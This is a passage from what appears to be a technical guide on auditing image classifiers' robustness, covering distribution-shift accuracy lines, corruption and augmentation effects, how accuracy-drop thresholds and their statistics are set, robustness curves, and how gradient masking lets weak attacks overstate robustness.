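Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely these lines hold, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). The straight line explained 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet set, 98.4% on the satellite images and 99.0% under synthetic fog on CIFAR-10. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

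They also showed how such a line can arise. Suppose each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift moves the two clouds closer together, to 0.7 of their original separation. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the shift, the probit score is then multiplied by about 0.7. A model with 97.7% accuracy has a probit score of 2, which falls to 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy. A model with 84.1% accuracy has a score of 1, which falls to 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy. The better model loses 5.8 points and the worse one 8.3, even though both scores shrink by the same factor.

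The exceptions matter more to an auditor. On the tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals therefore predicts almost nothing about accuracy at the new hospital, and only tests on slides from that hospital can show how well a model works there.

Gaussian noise was another exception. The line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images. This noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas photographs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%.

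Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the models that do best on familiar data do worst under shift. An auditor without labels for the new data can estimate accuracy under shift using the method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which is based on how often pairs of models give the same answer. The method relies on a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift.

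### Training on similar corruptions

A model may also score well on corruption tests because it was trained on similar alterations. Developers often use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Developers normally leave out the test corruptions, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that augmentations resembling those corruptions can still raise the score. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on motion blur even though it wasn't in their training data.

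In one study, researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image alterations. For each combination, they used another network's features to measure the distance between each test corruption and the nearest altered image. Error tended to be lower when that distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The nearest image matters more than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

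Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on both sets.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (blended alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
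| Patch Gaussian (patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian yield similar improvements on ImageNet-C, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the new corruptions, those improvements shrink to 5.3 points for AugMix and 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. Five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions aren't just harder. An auditor should therefore ask which augmentations were used in training and include some test corruptions that don't resemble any of them.

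### High and low frequencies

Training on one corruption can also make a model worse at another. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), noise training and adversarial training both improved CIFAR-10 networks' performance on noise and many kinds of blur, but worsened it on fog and changes in contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe contrast change.

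Their explanation uses Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it mainly damages fine detail, as blur does. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes alter.

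Yin and colleagues checked this by adding one wave pattern at a time to the images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When noise was confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

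Frequency is only part of the explanation. When researchers trained a network on low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. The noise lacked fog's shapes, which evidently mattered. AutoAugment, which mixes many kinds of alteration, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

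### Are noise errors and adversarial examples linked?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of one weakness. For a linear model, the connection is exact. If noise of standard deviation σ causes an error rate of μ on copies of an image, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. An adversarial example more than 20 times smaller than the noise is therefore just what a 1% error rate implies.

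Real networks aren't linear, but for most of the test images they examined, the distances they estimated with PGD were close to those given by this formula. They also use a theorem that holds for any model. If the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, however the model was trained.

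This doesn't conflict with the losses under fog, because the formula and the theorem apply to Gaussian noise, not weather. They make errors in a noise test useful evidence of adversarial weakness, but a test with no errors is much weaker evidence of robustness. If 1,000 noisy copies produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate the linear formula gives a distance of only 0.27 to an adversarial example.

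### Large pretrained models

Much larger training sets have improved corruption scores, though less than their size might suggest. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six groups of altered images, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. They fitted a formula to the average attack success rate, in per cent:

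attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

According to this fit, increasing the training set about 18,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, lowers the rate from 36% to 23%. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

The choice of data also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. Some SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues tentatively attribute this to poor-quality image-caption pairs from the web. This fits an earlier finding by Taori and colleagues that cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left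 effective robustness unchanged. Adding more images of the same kind seems to raise accuracy without raising effective robustness.

Unlike effective robustness, attack success rates don't correct for clean accuracy. In the example of the two clouds, the model with 97.7% clean accuracy loses 6% of its correct answers and the model with 84.1% loses 10%, though they are equally robust. Some of the apparent benefit of scale could therefore come from higher clean accuracy. Web-scale training sets probably also contain many blurry photographs and drawings, so the tests may not be much of a shift for models trained on them.

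Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The protection carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to new colours, much as one would expect from work on similar augmentations.

### Consistency across close variants

Language models now score so highly on easy questions about text and images that an average score hides most of their remaining unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 families of four questions each. One question, for example, asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family differ in names, clause order or picture layout, but share the same task and difficulty.

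Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues computed the chance that four tries at one question are all correct, and the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 tries in total, are all correct. These measures are strict, because one wrong answer in the six lowers a question's four-try score from 1 to 1/3 and also lowers the family's score.

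| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 1.8 points, and adding the three variants lowers it by another 13.3. The variants are only slightly harder than the originals, with four-try scores of 93.2% and 95.6% respectively. An audit that compared average accuracy before and after rewording would find almost no drop and would miss that the model fails on different questions in different families.

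Most of the decline comes from requiring correct answers to all four questions. If failures on the four questions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. A model that fails one question is therefore only slightly more likely to fail the others in that family, and a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will answer the next correctly.

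Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because it didn't test people on the variants. Four people each answered the original question in every family once, with 90.8% accuracy.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

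## What an accuracy-drop threshold means

In the last step of an audit, the auditor compares the accuracy drop with a limit, such as 5 percentage points. The verdict depends partly on how the auditor measures the drop.

### Four measures that can disagree

If a model's accuracy is a on clean inputs and r on altered inputs, the absolute drop is a − r and the relative drop is (a − r) / a. The table lists both drops, along with the accuracy under attack and the attack success rate, for two invented models and a program that always answers "cat" in a test with ten equally common classes.

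| | Model A | Model B | Always "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 55% | 10% |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 15 points | 0 |
| Relative drop | 36.8% | 21.4% | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 36.8% | 21.4% | 0 |

Model B has the smaller drop by either definition, but model A classifies more images correctly both before and after the attack, so A is normally the better one to deploy. The "cat" program never loses accuracy, so it would pass any limit on the drop. A limit on the drop therefore needs to be combined with a minimum accuracy.

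Absolute and relative drops can also rank two models differently. A fall from 90% to 72% is larger than a fall from 60% to 45% in absolute terms (18 points versus 15) but smaller in relative terms (20% versus 25%).

In an adversarial test, the attack success rate equals the relative drop. Under noise or blur, the share of correct answers lost can be larger than the relative drop, because a few wrong answers become correct by chance. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and blur makes 60 of those answers wrong but corrects 10 others. The absolute drop is 5.0 points, the relative drop is 5.3%, and the model has lost 6.4% of its correct answers. The model passes a "5%" limit if the limit refers to the absolute drop, but fails if it refers to either of the other two measures.

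### Accuracy lost before the attack

A limit on the drop also ignores any clean accuracy that a model lost in being made robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, the same set of four attacks, on every entry. The last column shows how far, on average, the robust models' clean accuracy is below that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

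| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy given up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 34.1 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 34.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 26.4 | 8.5 |

About half of these comparisons use a related design because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Training recipes and data may differ too, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary model on record and finds gaps of 7.7 to 29.5 points, but those partly reflect better designs.

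In the first row, the average robust model is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary one before any attack, and it loses another 34.1 points under attack. A limit on the accuracy drop applies only to the 34.1-point loss.

A 5-point limit would also rule out the model with the highest accuracy under attack on each of the four lists, because these models lose between 8.2 and 30.4 points at these budgets. The program that always answers "cat" would still pass.

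### Sampling error

The test images are only a sample, so the measured drop will differ somewhat from the drop over all the images the model could meet. Because the auditor scores the same images twice, the drop depends only on those whose result changes. If b images turn wrong and c turn right, out of n:

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( ((b + c)/n − drop²) / n )

The second formula comes from giving each image a value of 1 if its prediction changes from right to wrong, −1 if it changes from wrong to right and 0 otherwise, and taking the variance of those values. In the blur example, the standard error is √(0.0675/1,000), or 0.82 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 3.4 to 6.6 points. The true drop could plausibly be above or below a 5-point limit, so the test is inconclusive.

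| Images | Turned wrong | Turned right | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 points | −0.1 to 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 5.0 points | 3.4 to 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.5 to 5.5 |

Ten times as many images make the interval about a third as wide, but even 10,000 images leave this case undecided because the measured drop equals the limit. The number of images an auditor needs depends on how far the true drop is from the limit. If the true drop were 6 points, about 2,600 images would give a 50% chance that the whole interval lies above 5 points, and about 5,200 would give an 80% chance.

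An auditor who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would get a wider interval, 2.6 to 7.4 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of a paired difference as

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, each q is 1 − p, and ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same image. In the example ρ is about 0.58, which cuts the variance from 0.154 to 0.0675. Without pairing, the auditor would need 2.3 times as many images for the same precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it gains precision at no extra cost. It does require the auditor to keep the result for each image and not just the totals.

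With 100 images, the interval is unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation behind it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Bonett–Price interval, a version for small paired samples, adds one to both b and c and two to n before applying the formulas, and gives −0.8 to 10.6 points. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the test images thousands of times, doesn't solve the problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations of small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how email agents cope with differently worded requests, explains that when only a handful of results change, all in the same direction, the bootstrap treats them as a stable average. The median number of changed results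 in its own comparisons was 18, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than 10.

**Any drop, or too large a drop?** McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results. It asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain, so it tests for any drop at all. For the 1,000 images its p-value is below 0.000001, which makes it nearly certain that blur does some harm but leaves open whether the harm exceeds 5 points. For the 100 images the exact version gives

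p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

so the auditor can't even rule out that blur has no effect.

The exact version is too conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the exact test's actual rate averaged only 2.0%, and it missed more real differences than other versions did. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, and it detected more real differences than the exact test. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which in the example lowers p from 0.125 to 0.070.

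Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using either the exact test or the approximate test with a "continuity correction". *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses both, switching from the exact test to the approximate one at 25 changed results. Both tests are cautious, which favours the model in a robustness audit because they are more likely to miss a real drop.

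When the altered images come from an attack, c is zero and the drop is b/n. If 50 of 1,000 images become misclassified, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions) runs from 3.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The interval accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set, not for adversarial examples that the attack missed, so an interval wholly below the limit supports a pass only against that attack.

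An auditor has to decide beforehand whether a model passes when the interval includes the limit. *ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019), a system that automatically tests each new version of a model, lets the user choose whether to accept or reject a version when the data don't establish whether it meets the condition. Rejecting it is the natural choice for safety testing, so the model in the example would fail until a larger test showed that its drop was below 5 points.

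### Many tests against one limit

A full run of ImageNet-C compares 75 accuracy drops with the limit. In a smaller audit of 20 tests, if the true drop is 4.0 points on every test and the standard error is 0.8, each measured drop has an 11% chance of exceeding 5 points by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 89%. Tests on the same photographs share the same difficult images, so the real chance is between 11% and 89%. An auditor who fails a model on any measured drop above 5 points could easily fail one whose true drop is within the limit on every test.

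The opposite error arises when a developer can choose which result to publish. If the true drop is 6 points in all 20 tests, there is again up to an 89% chance that at least one measured drop is below 5 points.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test gets 0.25%, and the interval for the 1,000 images widens from 3.4–6.6 to 2.5–7.5 points. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests language models' knowledge of MRI scanners, applies it by multiplying each p-value by nine to compare two models in nine categories. Arawjo considers the correction too strict when comparisons share the same items, as they normally do in robustness tests.

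An auditor who fails a model when any one of 20 intervals lies above the limit needs to correct for multiple tests, since each interval could lie there by chance. Passing a model takes no correction if the auditor requires all 20 ordinary intervals to lie below the limit. If one true drop is too large, the model passes only if the interval for that drop wrongly falls below the limit, which is no more likely than in an audit with a single test.

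Testing successive versions on the same images causes a further problem. Renggli and colleagues start from a bound that holds for any data:

n = ln(1/γ) / (2t²)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, t is the tolerance in the measured accuracy and γ is the permitted chance of error. For a tolerance of one percentage point and a 0.01% chance of error, n is about 46,000. If developers test 32 versions but never see the results, γ has to be divided by 32, which raises n to 63,000. If they see whether each version passes, they can adjust the next one accordingly. There are 2³² possible sequences of 32 verdicts, so γ has to be divided by 2³², and n rises to 157,000. The system counts the tests and prompts for a new test set after the planned number.

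### Where the 5% comes from

None of the sources that use a 5% threshold derives that number. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the guide to a toolkit that simulates camera and sensor faults, mentions an accuracy loss above 5% only as an example of a change that might need action. It tells users to set their own limits before testing, based on the consequences of errors.

The source code of aprender's *Adversarial Robustness Testing*, part of a machine-learning library for the Rust programming language, sets 5% as the default maximum drop and gives no reason. It subtracts one accuracy from the other, so the limit is 5 percentage points. The same limit applies to three tests:

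| Test | Default strength | Built-in result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 95% → 92% | pass |
| PGD | ε = 0.03, ten steps of 0.01 | 95% → 88% | fail |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.05 | 95% → 93% | pass |

The accuracies are placeholders. In version 0.39.0, the test routine takes no model as input and produces these same figures for every user, so its verdicts don't reflect any user's model. An auditor has to connect the attack code to a model and write the test.

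The noise code also has a fault that would affect such a test. It draws random numbers between 0 and 0.5 instead of the 0 to 1 range the standard method requires, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.065 rather than 0.05. It also restarts from the same seed for every input, so every image gets the same noise pattern.

The 5% limit is relative in Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.metrics.accuracy_degradation_profile*, which by default requires at least 95% of baseline accuracy. A model with a baseline of 60% may lose 3 points under this rule and 5 under aprender's. Holistic AI's test measures accuracy on unaltered inputs, in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the test data, and reports degradation if fewer than 90% of these neighbourhoods reach the required accuracy. Performance thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary", according to the documentation for ValidMind's noise test,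 *RobustnessDiagnosis*.

The usual perturbation budgets have no firmer basis. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that they knew of no stated reasons for the standard values of ε. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for ε = 0.03. The usual argument is that a change of that size shouldn't alter the correct label, but this would justify many other values equally well. Both numbers in a rule such as "at most 5 points at ε = 0.03" are therefore conventions.

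### Why one limit gives different verdicts

The three aprender tests use the same accuracy-drop limit but differ greatly in difficulty. The FGSM budget is more than three times the PGD budget, and about three times the common 8/255, but FGSM takes only one step. Either attack could do more damage, depending on the model.

Results from earlier sections show that the same model can pass or fail depending on the attack, its budget and the test data. With a 5-point limit, the PyTorch tutorial's MNIST network passes under FGSM at ε = 0.05 but fails at ε = 0.10. At that limit, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network passes under FGSM but fails under PGD when both attacks have the same budget. With a 10-point limit, CLIP passes the frost test on ImageNet but fails it on photographs of food.

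A usable limit must specify the test data, the minimum clean accuracy, the attack settings and how to account for statistical uncertainty. For example, a limit could be that on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with clean accuracy of at least 90%, accuracy may fall by at most 20 points under ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 8/255, using 100 steps of 1/255 and ten random starts. The upper end of the 95% interval for the drop must also be below 20 points. Changing the number of steps changes the requirement, even if the 20-point limit stays the same.

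### Limits based on consequences

NRTK's advice to start from the consequences of errors can lead to a threshold very different from 5. Suppose a factory camera sorts 10,000 parts a day with 99% accuracy, and the staff can correct up to 300 errors a day. The camera already makes 100 errors, so the staff can handle 200 more. If the lens is dirty all day, the largest tolerable drop in accuracy is 2 points. If dirt affects only a tenth of the parts, accuracy on those parts can drop by 20 points. This reasoning works for dirt because somebody can estimate how often it occurs. But an attacker decides how often to use an image that fools the model, so an average over ordinary traffic doesn't show how much damage an attack could do.

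Some errors are also more serious than others. According to NRTK, a 2% drop in detection accuracy might be unimportant for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats. A hypothetical scanner checks 1,000 bags, 50 of which contain a weapon, and normally finds 48 of the weapons.

| Fault | Extra errors | Accuracy drop | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 20 missed weapons | 2.0 points | 56% instead of 96% |
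| Noise | 60 false alarms | 6.0 points | 96%, unchanged |

With a 5-point limit on the drop in accuracy, the scanner passes the blur test and fails the noise test. But if a missed weapon is as bad as 100 false alarms, blur does over 30 times as much harm as noise. A separate minimum for the share of weapons found would reveal this problem.

Limits for particular classes need more data. With 50 images of weapons, each miss changes the share detected by 2 points, and an interval of ±1.6 points like the one above would take about 1,000 images. Separate limits for 100 classes also mean 100 tests, so a model is more likely to fail at least one by chance.

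### A curve instead of one budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε and drawing the whole curve. Risse and colleagues later showed what a single budget can hide. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks that had the same design but different training, and the accuracies under PGD were:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
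| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255, where it trails by only one point. All three budgets are within the range researchers use for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues also checked 22 recent robustness papers and found that 12 gave results for only one ε, so an author could have picked a favourable value without readers noticing.

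Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found similar reshuffling among newer models. Across the ℓ2 budgets they tested, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of this movement may be chance, because they used 1,000 images per model and many models had similar scores. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard budget. So a model that is clearly ahead at the usual ℓ∞ budget will often stay ahead at larger ones, but an auditor can't assume it will.

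The auditor can draw the curve without running a separate attack for every ε. For each image, a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. The auditor sorts the sizes of these changes, called distances, and accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gets the same distances from fixed-budget attacks such as PGD by a binary search over ε for each image. Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the median distance if the auditor needs a single number.

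The auditor can also use the same list of distances to find the budget at which the model would fail. With 1,000 images and a limit of a 5-point drop, this is the 50th smallest distance among the images initially classified correctly. Reporting this budget is more informative than reporting a pass at a budget chosen by convention. For the PyTorch tutorial's network under FGSM, interpolation gives ε ≈ 0.06. A stronger attack could lower this value but not raise it.

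Reducing the curve to one score brings back some of the old problems. Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that matches, on each image, whichever real model is most resistant. This avoids choosing an ε, but the score depends on which models are compared, and robustness at large budgets can offset weakness at small ones. The score also depends on the norm. The model with the best index under ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

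Curves of accuracy against severity work the same way for noise and blur. NRTK advises users to limit the range to conditions the system will meet, and to look for cliffs, where making the image slightly worse causes a sudden loss of accuracy. A model that loses 4 points at the chosen severity and 30 at the next would pass a 5-point limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how sure the auditor is that conditions won't get slightly worse.

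### The case for a fixed limit

Someone looking at a curve still has to decide whether the model is good enough. Setting a limit on the accuracy drop before anyone has seen the results fixes the standard while nobody has a reason to excuse a bad one. Software can then check the model against the limit automatically, which matters to a team that produces a new version every day.

Fixed limits are most useful for catching regressions, meaning versions that are worse than their predecessors. If developers test every version with the same attack, images and settings, it matters less that the settings are partly arbitrary, because the aim is only to detect a change. Renggli and colleagues' system accepts conditions such as "the new model must be at least one point more accurate than the old one" or "it may change at most 10% of the old model's predictions". Checking the second condition doesn't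 require labels, so a sudden rise in changed predictions on blurred images can warn developers of a fault before anyone has worked out which model is right.

A regression test should set separate minimums for clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because the drop between them can grow even when both improve. Suppose version 1 scores 92% on clean images and 80% under attack, and version 2 scores 95% and 81%. Version 2 is better on both, but its drop has grown from 12 points to 14, so a 13-point limit on the drop would reject it. The test should also compare every version with the same reference model. If each version is instead allowed to lose half a point compared with the one before, accuracy can fall 5 points over ten versions without failing a test.

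## When an attack fails but the model is not robust

A model can pass an adversarial audit because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist, and a common reason is gradient masking. FGSM and PGD use the input gradient to choose how to change the input, so a gradient that is zero, random or misleading can make them fail without making the model more robust.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

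The logistic regression in the FGSM section had a score of 0.75 on its example input, and its label changed at ε = 0.15. Multiplying all its weights by 40 raises the score to 30. Every predicted label stays the same, so the label still changes at ε = 0.15. But the probability p of the correct label is now about 1 − 10⁻¹³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed input gradient, −(1 − p) × w, is then zero, so FGSM doesn't move the input at any budget.

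Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same fault in networks with no defence. On many of the images where FGSM failed, the loss was below 10⁻⁸. They instead aimed the attack at the second most likely label, for which the loss is large. For one small CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255, this cut accuracy from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD. The fault was milder in networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

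Operations without a usable derivative also stop an attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the derivative is zero. An attacker can still change what the classifier receives by raising 0.63 to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around the zero derivative with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). BPDA rounds as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats the output as equal to the input, which gives a derivative of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

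Even standard network parts weaken gradient-based attacks a little. A ReLU unit passes on no gradient while its input is negative, and max pooling passes gradient only through the largest value in each group. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units in one network, so the gradient computed before the step was no longer accurate after it. Using smoother functions on the backward pass usually lowered accuracy under attack by only about a percentage point, but for one network that reads house numbers, it lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%.

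Some defences run a network many times, feeding each output back in, so the backward pass multiplies many factors together. A hundred factors of 0.8 shrink the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.2 enlarge it about 80 million times.

Randomness in a model makes its gradient change from one run to the next. For example, if a model adds random noise to its input, a pixel's gradient might be +1 on 60% of runs and −1 on the rest. Raising the pixel increases the average loss, but an attack that uses one run per step will lower the pixel 40% of the time. If the attack averages the gradient over 25 runs at each step, it will lower the pixel only 15% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

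In the last case, the gradient is accurate but combines two terms that favor opposite changes to the input. An attack on the margin is designed to lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's. Suppose increasing a feature lowers the correct score at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. The margin shrinks at a rate of 2, so the attack increases the feature. If the correct score then levels off while the rival's keeps falling, the attack ends at the edge of the budget with the input still classified correctly. Decreasing the feature would have raised the rival's score, eventually past the correct one.

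Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe this problem and measure it with a ratio. Among the pixels where the two terms disagree, they add up the net gradient over the pixels that each term dominates, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. On four defences with high ratios, PGD succeeded more often when it only tried to raise the rival's score than when it attacked the whole margin. Their own attack begins each restart with one term, alternating between the two across restarts, and then switches to the full margin. It reduced the accuracy of six of 17 defences by more than 2% beyond the best other single attack. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, a training method described below, as a major cause of imbalanced gradients.

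### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences to see how common such faults were. All nine came from papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, and their designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. Corrected attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

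The table gives the results for which they quote an earlier accuracy under attack.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Reported accuracy | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean photographs | over 60% | 0% |
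| Random resizing and padding | changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces it with a more probable image nearby | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns 0.66 into 1111110000. Changing the input to 0.67 leaves the encoding the same, so a special attack was built for this defense, but it proved too weak. The same attack was also used for adversarial training, and the resulting network was less robust than one adversarially trained without the encoding, which kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. Gradient masking can therefore make a model less robust by leading a developer to train against a weak attack.

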